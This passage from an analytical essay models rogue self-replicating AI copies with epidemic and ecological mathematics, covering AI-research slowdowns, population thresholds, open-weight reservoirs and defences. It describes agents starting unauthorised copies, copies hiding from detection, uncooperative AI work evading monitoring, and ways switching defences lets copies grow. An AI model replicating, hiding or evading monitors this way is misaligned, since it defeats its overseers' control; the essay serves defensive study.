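of their effort. Halving the copying rate lowers r from 0.4 to 0.15 a day and is worth up to 62% of the effort. Doubling the removal rate lowers r only to 0.3 and is worth up to 25%. The stronger claim is therefore true of weak measures that take up a lot of scarce skill, and false of strong ones that other people can carry out.

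The effect of slowing on political will is harder to model. A slower outbreak may seem less urgent, and *COVID-19: losing battles or winning the war?* warns that falling case numbers tempt governments and the public to relax too early. But a slower outbreak also gives officials more time to agree on a costly measure, and the pandemic comparisons do not separate the two effects.

### Slowing AI research

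AI research is also self-amplifying, in a looser sense. Better AI systems help researchers build still better ones, though there are no cases to count and no R. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of the leading AI companies with 1,386 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs more time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the cause in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He addresses the premise that no remedy arrives by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. He thinks there was no good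 answer in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. Current models do both, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains why he wants to slow AI development rather than stop it. He considers a halt infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks the present period is the most dangerous, and that the industry has to go through it slowly enough to steer the technology.

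Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

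The delay is much shorter when measured by how far it postpones dangerous capabilities. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled this postponement and found a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the effect is about the same as slowing progress by 6% for six weeks. The estimate doesn't count any security and alignment work the company completes in those weeks, which is the purpose Amodei gave for the delay.

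Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays aren't longer because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

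The remedy formula roughly estimates what such delays are worth. If the chance of solving the safety problem is the same every day, a delay of a given length cuts the chance of being too late by a fixed proportion, whatever the original deadline. The averages of one year and five years in the table are illustrations, since nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Cut in the chance of being too late, if a solution takes 1 year on average | The same, if it takes 5 years |
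|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 14-day wait for each model | 37 days | 10% | 2% |
| 60-day wait for each model | 126 days | 29% | 7% |
| The extra time Amodei hopes for | 1 to 2 years | 63% to 86% | 18% to 33% |

Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Their result comes from the same model as the AI Futures Project's figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

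Most of the critics want a longer delay or a full stop. Lifland calls the waiting periods helpful and would lengthen them, but he expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. American companies do not have that long a lead over Chinese ones, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He and Amodei both think delay is useful if a solution comes in time. They disagree about how long a solution will take and whether American action could provide enough time without China.

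The mathematician Olle Häggström comes closer to saying that slowing is worthless. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop because driving more slowly still leads over the edge. The comparison fits a harm that happens once and is permanent. He assumes six more generations of models before the point of no return and calculates that a 14-day delay for each would postpone it by 84 days, which is well above Gould and Bostock's 37. Yet he says he would normally be grateful for three extra months of life. He objects that Amodei could choose to stop and has not.

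The fog comparison leaves out what the driver might learn on the way. If the fog may lift, or a passenger is checking a map, a slower car is more likely to stop before the edge. Amodei is betting on something similar. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risk acceptable. If that claim is wrong, the remedy he expects won't come, and the delay provides only extra days.

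A model from EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the clearest case in which changing the pace alone would achieve nothing. It divides the work AI does to build new AI into a part that cooperates with human oversight and a part that undermines it. Each part tends to produce successors like itself, and some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Under the group's central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%. The model measures this rise against the growth of automation rather than time, so the pace of development affects only how soon the share reaches that level.

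In the model, the amount of monitoring relative to development changes the outcome. About three times as much keeps the uncooperative share below 10%. A slowdown could therefore help if work on monitoring tools continued at its old pace while development slowed, but it would achieve nothing if both slowed equally. EleutherAI warns that several of its most important estimates rest on weak evidence, and better data could raise or lower the 25% substantially.

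Other sceptics doubt that a slowdown will happen. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who thought in June 2026 that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and saw no great cause for concern. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, but a delay by one company does little to slow AI development if its rivals carry on.

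### When the argument holds

For slowing to be worth exactly nothing, the premises have to be true in a strict form:

- R stays above 1 with every measure in force, and the threat reaches its harmful size before a shortage of hosts can stop it.
- All the harm comes from a single event at that size, with no damage on the way that depends on speed, and nobody values the extra days for their own sake.
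- There is no chance that the bought time will let anyone find a remedy, bring R below 1 by other means or make the event less harmful.

This list already covers the exception for elimination. If defenders have a plan that could eliminate the threat before it does its harm, and the delay makes the plan more likely to succeed, then there is some chance of a remedy and the last condition is false. The same is true of a plan that would only hold the threat at a tolerable size.

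Slowing a threat can be worse than doing nothing if it diverts more effort from the remedy than the extra time makes up for, or if damage builds up while defenders wait for the threat to grow large enough to trigger their response.

A worm clearly does not meet the last condition if the software supplier is already patching the weakness it exploits. A replicator on television boxes whose maker has stopped issuing updates comes closer to meeting it, unless owners can be persuaded to unplug the boxes or internet providers to disconnect them.

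## When a partial cut is enough

In the simple model of growth, R is the same for ten copies as for a million, so a measure that leaves it above 1 can only slow the growth. But if the copying rate rises or the removal rate falls as the copies multiply, R rises with their number. This could happen because many copies working together succeed where a few would fail, or because the people removing them have more work than they can handle. R can then be below 1 for a small population and above 1 for a large one, and the size at which it crosses 1 is a population threshold. Defenders can turn growth into decline without finding every copy, either by pushing the number of copies below the threshold or by raising the threshold above the number of copies.

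### How cooperation creates a threshold

In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka, researchers at Harvard University and NTT Research, published a model of cooperating copies in *Ecology of AI Agents*. In the model, a copy is any running AI system that can help add more. The new copies may be models started on hijacked machines, agents paid for with stolen access keys, or existing agents that join in, as happened in the Hugging Face hack.

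Each round lasts as long as one attempt to add copies. A successful attempt adds an average of κ copies for each copy taking part, and a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears each round. If the copies work alone and each succeeds with probability q, a population of N gains κ × q × N copies a round and loses μ × N. Doubling N doubles both, so R, the ratio of gains to losses, is κ × q/μ at any population size.

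When the copies cooperate, all N of them make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). The average change per round is

N × (κ × p(N) − μ).

The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ, the success rate it needs to replace its losses. R is the actual success rate divided by this required rate.

To work out how p(N) rises with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat breaking into a machine as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that searching one level deeper solves a constant fraction of the cases that still fail, while multiplying the work by a constant factor. They also assume that copies divide the search among themselves and share what they find, so that the useful work is proportional to N. Together these give

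p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate of a population of N₀ that somebody has tested, and β is the collaboration gain, which sets how fast the chance of failure falls as copies join. If p* is the needed success rate, the critical population is

N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − p*))^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. This is weak cooperation, since going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate only to 12%. The formula still gives a critical population of about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would find an R of 0.5 and might conclude that the model could not spread, although a population of 500 copies would grow.

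Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. The recent review *The spread of non‐native species* describes how the effect can keep an invading species from becoming established, because the few individuals that travel far ahead of the rest die out even in suitable habitat.

### Removing copies slightly faster

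If defenders facing such a population raise the removal rate by a tenth, the success rate it needs to sustain itself rises from 20% to 22%, and the critical population rises from 463 to about 955. A population of 700 succeeds in about 21% of its attempts, so it would grow before the change and shrink after it.

If each success adds one copy per member (κ = 1), the population at first shrinks by just under 1% a round on average, then faster as it gets smaller and less capable. After about 31 rounds it falls below 463, and the defenders can return to the old removal rate without restarting the growth. A one-off removal can also work here, although it only delays the growth when R is the same at every size. Deleting 40% of the 700 copies leaves 420, which is too few to maintain their numbers.

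How far a small measure moves the threshold depends on the collaboration gain, and there is little evidence about its size. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it from results that OpenAI published for one, four and sixteen agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of writing working attacks on known software flaws, the gain was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much the model reasoned. On a test of difficult web searches, it was as high as 0.328. The table combines these values with the other numbers in the example.

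| Collaboration gain | Critical population if growth needs a 20% success rate | Critical population if growth needs 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1,780 | 4,900 |
| 0.035 | 463 | 955 |
| 0.069 | 88 | 127 |
| 0.328 | 23 | 25 |

The threshold is high and easy to move when cooperation is weak. When cooperation is strong, the threshold is low, and removing copies 10% faster hardly changes it.

The threshold is also less sharp than the formula suggests, because the formula gives only averages. With κ at 1 and a fifth of the copies disappearing each round, 420 copies become 756 after a success and 336 after a failure. A population that defenders had just pushed below 463 would therefore be well above it again a round later about one time in five. To prevent a single success from bringing it back above 463, they would have to cut it below 257. Smaller gains per success would make the threshold sharper.

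### Lessons from the gypsy moth

Pest controllers have experience with thresholds of this kind. Gypsy moths have trouble finding mates when there are few of them, and predators take a larger share of a small population. Liebhold and Bascompte (2003), in *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species*, fitted a model to records of isolated gypsy moth populations. When a population was small, killing a little over 80% of it was enough, and the survivors died out on their own.

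Blackwood, Berec and colleagues (2012), in *Bioeconomic synergy between tactics for insect eradication*, calculated how different measures change the moth's threshold. With no control, a population grows if it has more than 1.24 egg masses per hectare, and their calculations started with 10. Spraying that killed 60% of the insects every year raised the threshold above 10 and eradicated the moths in ten generations, while spraying that killed 95% took two. The cheapest programme killed 85%. Tripling the number of rodents that eat the pupae only about doubled the threshold, which left it below 10, so the moths would have kept spreading however long people kept it up.

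Another tactic, mating disruption, raises the threshold directly without killing any moths. It fills the air with false scent trails so that males cannot find females. Blackwood and colleagues found that combining it with moderate spraying eradicated the moths much faster than either did alone.

The counterpart for cooperating AI copies would be to cut the channels they use to share discoveries. Lowering the collaboration gain from 0.035 to 0.025 raises the critical population from 463 to 1,780, a bigger change than removing copies a tenth faster would produce. Defenders could also split the population. If they divided 700 copies into two groups of 350 that could not communicate, each group would be below the critical population of 463 and would shrink, even though the split itself deleted no copies.

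### Responders who run out of capacity

A threshold can exist even if copies never cooperate, because human responders can deal with only so many cases a day. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, modelled this limit for German health offices tracing the contacts of people with the coronavirus. In the model, tracing works well until the offices find more new cases per day than they can handle. They then miss more and more contacts, who go on to infect others.

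In one simulation, travellers brought 4,000 unnoticed infections into the country, most of them within a week. When tracing offices could keep up with 718 new cases a day, case numbers slowly returned to their old level. With a limit of 470, the same influx overwhelmed them and the epidemic grew out of control.

Cases can also pass the tracing limit without a sudden wave. Testing and tracing could contain the virus as long as people who did not know they had it infected fewer than 1.89 others on average. When Contreras and colleagues raised that average from 1.8 to 2.0 in their model, cases crept up for about 100 days, then passed the tracing limit and rose steeply without any further change in behaviour.

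The same thing can happen with AI copies. The population in the earlier example grows at 40% a day after ordinary losses. Suppose a team of responders can remove half of the copies present each day, up to 400. With 600 copies, the daily gain is 240 and the team can remove 300, so the number falls. With 1,500 copies, the gain is 600 and the team can remove only 400, so the number rises. The threshold is 1,000 copies, where the daily gain and the number the team can remove are both 400.

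Halving the copying rate lowers the growth rate to 15% a day. At that rate, a population needs about 2,670 copies to gain 400 a day, the number responders remove. Any population between 1,000 and 2,670 therefore stops growing and starts to shrink. On its own, the measure would only slow growth, but here it reverses growth because responders now remove copies faster than new ones are added.

Whether a partial cut is enough depends on timing. Suppose the responders have just lost control and 1,100 copies are running. The last column of the table shows how long the measure must stay in place before fewer than 1,000 copies remain and the responders can manage without it.

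| Copies when copying is halved | Days since there were 1,100 | Days the measure has to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1,500 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 2,500 | 6.8 | 15 |
| 2,700 | 7.1 | no length is enough |

On the eighth day there are about 3,450 copies. Halving the copying rate at that point still helps, cutting growth from 980 copies a day to about 120, but it can no longer reverse it. It also reduces the share of copies the defenders would have to delete to get back under the threshold, from 71% to 23%.

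Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2020), in *Low case numbers enable long-term stable pandemic control without lockdowns*, found the same dependence on timing for the coronavirus. While tracing works, people can have up to 61% of their normal risky contacts and case numbers will stay under control. Once cases exceed the tracing capacity, the limit is 42%. The uncertainty ranges are wide (47% to 76% and 38% to 47%), but a country at 55% of normal contacts, for example, could be stable with few cases and lose control with many.

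In that model, a strict lockdown that begins as soon as cases pass the tracing limit needs to last only a few days. A lockdown that begins four weeks later and cuts contacts to a quarter of normal needs to last four weeks. A slightly weaker one that begins at the same time fails. A mild lockdown that begins very late does not restore control even if it never ends.

These results come from models, and the sharp limit on tracing is a simplification, since real offices would fall behind gradually. But the effect does not depend on one set of equations. Heidecke, Fuhrmann and Barbarossa (2024), in *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine*, also found that testing and tracing work less well when many people have the virus. Xue and Wang, in *Backward Bifurcation*, studied treatment that rises with the number of cases up to a limit and then stays constant,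 like the removals in the example. They proved that if the limit is low enough, the same disease can settle at either of two levels. Xu and Ren (2016), in *Propagation Effect of a Virus Outbreak on a Network*, applied the idea to computer viruses and found that limited capacity to clean machines affects both whether a virus dies out and how common it becomes.

### Copies that cooperate too little

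Nobody has measured a critical population in real AI agents, and Crawley and Tanaka do not present their model as a forecast. The model assumes that each success adds copies in proportion to the number that already exist, that there are always enough machines, and that defenders remove the same fraction of a large population as of a small one. The obvious objection is that agents may not cooperate well enough for any of this to matter.

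Some evidence supports this. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared 260 set-ups and found that adding more agents stops helping once a single agent is good enough at the task. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), also questions whether large swarms of agents bring dramatic gains in ability. In the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, each copy produced fewer new copies as their number rose, whereas cooperation should have led each to produce more.

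None of this rules out a threshold. The 260 set-ups all had the same computing budget, so extra agents had to share it, whereas a copy on a hijacked machine adds computing power. The worm was running out of machines, and its copies shared a fixed pool of GPUs. The model also doesn't require dramatic gains, since a 29-fold increase in numbers only has to double the success rate. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study in which success at reproducing software kept rising with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024.

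A small increase in removals achieves more when cooperation runs into limits. If a bottleneck such as a shared message channel makes the useful work level off, the critical population in one illustration rises from 463 to about 550. If members of large groups get in each other's way, only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow. When extra removals raise the success rate needed for growth to 22%, the threshold with the bottleneck rises from about 550 to about 1,500. With congestion, the success rate never gets above 20.5%, so no population can grow.

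If cooperation made no difference, growth would depend only on whether a single copy could replace itself. If it could not, the copies would die out whatever their number, and there would be no threshold for defenders to push them below. Otherwise they would grow from any number, and a partial cut that left R above 1 would only slow them. Better models come closer to growing from any number, because the critical population falls as their success rate rises. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 12%, the critical population would fall from 463 to about 244, and at 20% the 16 agents would already be at the threshold.

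Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose population pacing. A laboratory would increase the number of agents in steps, in a controlled environment, and measure at each step how often they break into machines or get their weights out. It would then estimate the critical population, keep its deployments below that number, and repeat this for every new model. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for teams of agents on security tasks stop at 16. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents, so populations far above those in these examples will be common.

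The measurements would be expensive. With a collaboration gain of 0.035, reliably distinguishing the success rate of 16 agents from that of 32 would take about 3,300 runs at each size. Comparing 16 with 1,024 would take only about 140 runs at each size, but each run at the larger size would need 1,024 agents. The laboratory would also need to know how quickly defenders elsewhere find and remove copies, which it cannot learn from its own tests. Ecologists have trouble with similar measurements. Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, note that researchers have measured few Allee effects in nature, partly because it is hard to link a mechanism to a change in population size.

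### Copies that hide too well

Limited capacity creates a threshold only if responders can find copies faster than they multiply while there are few of them. In the example, they find half of the copies each day, against growth of 40%. If the copies hide well enough that the team finds only 30% a day, the population grows at any size, so there is no threshold to push it below. Similarly, in Contreras and colleagues' 2021 model, health offices controlled the outbreak when they traced 66% of contacts but only slowed it when they traced 33%.

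A slowing measure can restore a threshold that hiding has removed. With copying halved, the hidden copies grow at 15% a day, so a team that finds 30% of them a day can again remove them faster than they spread, as long as there are fewer than about 2,670. Above that number, the copies grow by more than the team's limit of 400 a day. If the team found only 10% a day, halving the copying rate would not be enough, and extra staff would not help until detection improved.

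Cooperating may also make it harder for copies to hide, because copies that pool their discoveries have to send messages, and larger groups send more of them. Crawley and Tanaka mention that the removal rate might rise with the size of the population if defenders detect larger groups more easily. That would raise the critical population. If detection improved faster with size than cooperation did, there would be no threshold, and large populations would shrink too. Copies that kept silent to avoid detection would lose the advantage of numbers, since each would have to replace itself without help.

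## When a shrinking threat is still not under control

Bringing R below 1 makes a threat die out only if no new copies arrive from outside, different kinds of copy do not help one another, the defences stay the same, and no group of copies is so hard to remove that it keeps growing while the rest shrink. Cadotte constructs a counterexample for each of the first three conditions, and another example in which riskier agents leave more descendants and push the population's average past a safety limit. These examples are mathematical, so they show what can happen under stated assumptions but not how often it happens with real agents.

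### A source that keeps producing copies

Suppose each copy starts 0.05 new copies a day and defenders remove a tenth of the copies daily. R is 0.5, and the line of descent from a single copy ends after two weeks on average. Now let two new copies arrive from outside every day. Each arrival leads to an average of two copies, including itself, and each copy lasts ten days, so every arrival adds 20 copy-days. With two arrivals a day, the population settles at 40 copies. With F arrivals a day, it settles at

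F/(d − b).

Every line dies out, yet the chance of finding no copies at all on a given day is less than one in a trillion.

| New copies per copy per day (b) | R | Steady population with two arrivals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 200 |
| 0.099 | 0.99 | 2,000 |

Getting R just below 1 therefore helps much less than getting it well below 1. But even stopping all copying would only cut the population from 40 to 20, and halving the number of arrivals would cut it just as much.

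If the source grows, so does the population of copies. With arrivals doubling every 30 days, there would be about 126,000 copies after a year, even though R would still be 0.5. Cadotte considers a company whose agents are allowed to copy themselves to share large tasks. A few of these agents start copies outside the permitted environment. If 10,000 agents each did so once in 5,000 days, two unauthorised copies would appear a day. A million agents with the same failure rate would produce 200 a day and keep 4,000 running, though a test of any one agent would give the same result in both cases.

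A steady source can also overwhelm the people who remove copies. The team in the earlier example, which removed up to 400 copies a day against growth of 40%, could contain any outbreak of fewer than 1,000 copies. With more than 80 arrivals a day, it would lose control however few copies it started with.

The number of copies can fall to zero while the total damage keeps rising. Cadotte shows this for a source that produces two copies on the first day, one on the second, two-thirds of a copy on the third, and so on. The total number of arrivals has no upper limit, but this hardly matters in practice, because about 13 copies would arrive in the first year and fewer than five more in the following nine.

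A company can reduce escapes from its own systems, for example by requiring approval before an agent creates another. Nobody has that kind of control over publicly downloadable weights. The publisher can take down the original file but cannot recall the files people have saved, and anyone who has one can make more. Deleting running copies of the model does not remove these saved files, and each file can be used repeatedly to start new copies. As small open-weight models come closer to being able to replicate, more of these files could start an outbreak.

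A reservoir may also be easy to overlook. If somebody released one copy every 100 days on average, a network where R was 0.5 would have no copies 87% of the time. If defenders relaxed because of the quiet months and let R return to 5, the next release would have a four in five chance of taking off.

### Leaks in AI development

The model of AI development by David Johnston of EleutherAI has a similar source, in which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Johnston calls this leakage and puts it at about 6% of cooperative work. Against this, monitoring detects half of all misbehaviour, and developers have fixed a little over half of what it detects, or about 28% of the total.

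Without leakage, the uncooperative share of AI work would shrink towards zero under these estimates, because uncooperative systems pass on their traits no more effectively than cooperative ones do and correction removes 28% of what they produce. With leakage, the model's share would settle at about 16% if correction stayed at 28%. It settles at 25% because uncooperative systems also find ways to evade monitoring, so correction falls to about 19% as their share rises.

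Halving the leakage would keep the share below 10%, and so would fixing known problems about six times as fast. But no increase in speed would get the share much below 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have detected.

These figures depend heavily on how much misbehaviour can reproduce itself. Johnston acknowledges that not all of it can today, but he assumes that all of it can because he expects the self-reproducing proportion to grow. If only a tenth could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%.

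The observed rate of misbehaviour only partly distinguishes safe futures from unsafe ones. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the futures that EleutherAI simulated. It did so in 60% of the simulated futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour. But for every safe path there was an unsafe one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the safe path's rate indefinitely.

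### Two lines that grow only together

Two kinds of copy may each be unable to sustain themselves but able to supply what the other lacks. One might steal login details, for example, while the other finds computing power. In Cadotte's model, a line by itself shrinks by a quarter every generation. If its partner has x copies, each generation multiplies its numbers by

0.75 + 0.75 × x/(1,000 + x).

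The original model counts in abstract units, and one unit here stands for 1,000 copies. The multiplier exceeds 1 when the partner has more than 500 copies, and it approaches 1.5 as the partner becomes very common. Two lines of 1,000 copies each grow by 12.5% in the first generation and faster after that. After 15 generations they total about 127,600 copies, while either line alone would have shrunk to 13.

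Whether the lines grow or shrink depends on how many copies they start with. Two lines that each start with 510 copies grow to a combined 7,745 after 30 generations, while two that each start with 490 shrink to a combined 188. If neither line has more than 250 copies, both shrink by at least 10% a generation.

This is a population threshold like the one for cooperating copies of a single kind, but it is easier to miss. A laboratory that tested the two kinds separately would find an R of 0.75 for each, however many copies it tested.

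The dependence also helps defenders, because they need to attack only one of the lines. Suppose each line has 1,000 copies and defenders delete 80% of one. By the same equations, the untouched line falls below 500 within seven generations, and both then die out. If defenders delete only 70%, the reduced line recovers before its partner has shrunk far enough for both to die out.

For this to happen among AI copies, each kind would have to gain a lot from the other, and the two would have to meet while both were common enough. The model also assumes that there are always more machines to take over. Two kinds that competed for the same machines would gain less from each other.

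### Defences that fail when they alternate

Switching between defences can let a population of AI copies grow even if each defence would wipe it out when left in place. Suppose the copies run on servers and home devices. Copies on servers can break only into home devices, and vice versa. Each copy makes two new ones if it can and is gone by the next generation. The security team can protect only one kind of machine at a time.

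Under regime A, the team protects the home devices. Copies on home devices each put two copies on servers, but copies on servers have nowhere to go. Regime B protects the servers, so the reverse happens. The matrices below, which are Cadotte's, record this, with a semicolon separating the two rows:

A = [0 2; 0 0]

B = [0 0; 2 0]

The rows show where the new copies are and the columns show where their parents are, with servers first and home devices second. The 2 in A therefore means that each copy on a home device produces two new copies on servers.

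Applying A twice gives A × A, which is all zeros, so the population is gone after two generations. The same is true of B. But applying A and then B gives

BA = [0 0; 0 4].

Each copy on a home device becomes four copies on home devices after two generations, which is a doubling per generation. The table starts with 100 copies on home devices.

| Generation | Regime A throughout | Regime B throughout | Alternating, starting with A |
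|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 on home devices |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 on servers |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 400 on home devices |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 800 on servers |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 on home devices |

Replacing each zero in the matrices with 0.1, so that every kind of copy leaves a few successors of every kind, does not stop the growth. Either regime alone then eventually cuts the population by about 45% a generation, but alternating them still doubles it.

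Whether the copies survive depends on timing. If the team tossed a coin each generation to choose which machines to protect, the copies would have only a one in 1,024 chance of lasting ten generations. Cadotte proves that, with the 0.1 version of the matrices, the population also dies out under any pattern of switching if the team keeps each choice for at least two generations. Numbers may still rise briefly after a switch.

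If each kind of copy leaves fewer than one successor in total under every regime, the number of copies falls at every step, whatever the order or schedule of the regimes. The example does not meet this condition because A allows a copy on a home device to leave two successors. More generally, defenders can give the two kinds of copy different weights and check whether every regime lowers the weighted total. No weights work in this example, because A would require one copy on a home device to count for more than two on servers, and B would require the opposite.

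A team that moves its protection around is at risk only if copies can move to what it has just stopped protecting. Real systems change their rules when engineers patch software or shift work between platforms, but a patch usually stays in place, so the rules are less likely to switch back and forth regularly.

### Copies that survive the defence

The average rate of unauthorised copying can also rise without any agent changing its behaviour. Cadotte considers two types of agent, a safer one that creates an unauthorised copy in 1% of standard trials and a riskier one that does so in 51%. At first a tenth of the agents are the riskier type, so the average is 6%, within a safety limit of 11%. But the riskier agents leave twice as many descendants, so their share rises to 18% after one generation and 31% after two. The average rises to 10% and then to 16%, which is over the limit.

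With ten trials per generation over eight generations, the expected number of unauthorised copies would be 22. It would be about five if both types left the same number of descendants.

A defence can cause the same kind of shift by removing some copies faster than others. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, 990 visible and ten well hidden, and each starts 0.2 new copies a day. Defenders remove 30% of the visible copies a day, but only 15% of the hidden ones. R is then 0.67 for the visible copies and 1.33 for the hidden ones.

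| Day | Visible copies | Hidden copies | Total | New copies per copy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 244 | 20 | 264 | 0.69 |
| 35 | 30 | 58 | 87 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 2 | 201 | 203 | 1.32 |
| 92 | 0 | 995 | 995 | 1.33 |

The total falls by 91% in the first five weeks, so the defence appears to be working. By the end of the third month the total is back where it started, and nearly all the copies are now of the kind that the defence handles badly. The defence has still helped a great deal, because removing only a tenth of all copies each day would have left about ten million by day 92. But the defenders would be wrong to treat the early fall as evidence that the threat was ending. Recording how they found each copy, and whether the survivors were becoming harder to find, would give them an earlier warning than the total.

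Selection requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how many further copies they leave. Copies with identical weights can still inherit different tools, instructions and notes like those in Anthropic's experiments. No new variation is necessary if the population is mixed from the start, for instance because two criminals have released different worms.

A source that never stops makes it more likely that a dangerous variant will appear. Cadotte compares this to an animal virus that spreads poorly among people but gets another chance to adapt each time it crosses over. In the population of 40 copies, the existing copies start a total of two new ones a day. Suppose one in 10,000 of these new copies is a variant with an R of 2, which has an even chance of dying out early. A variant would then take hold about once every 27 years. If 200 copies arrived each day instead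 of two, one would take hold about every 100 days.

EleutherAI's main model omits this kind of selection because it treats all uncooperative work as equally good at reproducing itself. If some of it reproduced better, that part would come to dominate, and uncooperative work as a whole would spread more effectively. In a rougher analysis, letting leakage and the ability to spread vary over time reduced the share of simulated futures that stayed below the 10% line from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

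### When it is better to contain a tumour

Doctors have long known that treatments can select for resistance. Antibiotics can kill the susceptible bacteria in a patient while resistant ones survive and cause later infections. For some cancers, trying to prevent resistance by treating aggressively enough to kill every cancer cell can make matters worse.

A large tumour often contains a few cells that a drug cannot kill. Viossat and Noble (2021), in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, asked what happens if doctors use just enough of the drug to keep the tumour at a constant size. The drug-sensitive cells then keep competing with the resistant ones for space and nutrients. Killing the sensitive cells frees the resistant ones from this competition, an effect biologists call competitive release.

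In the main example, 230,000 of a tumour's ten billion cells are resistant. While doctors hold the tumour at that size, the resistant cells double every 22 days. If doctors instead kill all the sensitive cells at once, the resistant ones double about every week at first.

| Treatment in the model | Days until the tumour exceeds its starting size | Days until it reaches a lethal size |
|---|---|---|
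| None | 0 | 226 |
| All sensitive cells killed at once | 186 | 412 |
| Highest tolerable dose throughout | 236 | 463 |
| Containment at the starting size, with the same maximum dose | 318 | 568 |

The resistant cells eventually take over in every row. Containment only slows their growth, but here it gives the patient more time than a futile attempt to eliminate them. If a cure is possible, there is a case for aggressive treatment.

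Viossat and Noble's result assumes that the drug slows the sensitive cells, which would otherwise grow, that it does nothing to the resistant ones, that resistant cells grow more slowly when there are more sensitive cells, and that few cells become resistant after treatment begins. If the two kinds of cell do not compete, containment is likely to do worse than the highest dose. If the resistant cells are only partly resistant, it may be better to switch to the highest dose before containment fails. Containment can work indefinitely only if sensitive cells hold back resistant ones much more than resistant cells hold back each other. *Tumor containment for Norton-Simon models* (2022), a follow-up paper, adds that if resistant cells help sensitive ones to grow, a more aggressive treatment might not even leave fewer sensitive cells.

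Evidence from patients is still limited. Viossat and Noble cite promising results from one small trial in advanced prostate cancer. A randomised trial comparing pausing and restarting hormone tablets with taking them every day is in follow-up, according to the cancer trials group ANZUP. ecancer's *Mathematical analysis of best therapy choice* reports an analysis of infections and tumours in which containment is better in some situations and aggressive treatment in others.

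The antibiotic lesson applies to AI copies if they differ in how easily defenders can remove them and pass that difference on to new copies, both of which are plausible. The lesson is a reason to look for hidden copies while still removing the visible ones.

The tumour lesson has much stricter requirements. Some copies must be beyond the reach of any available measure, and the removable copies must hold them back by occupying machines they need. If there are a million copies and a billion vulnerable machines, deleting the removable copies frees at most a thousandth of the machines, so the remaining copies gain almost nothing. The removable copies must also not help the others, for example by sharing stolen passwords.

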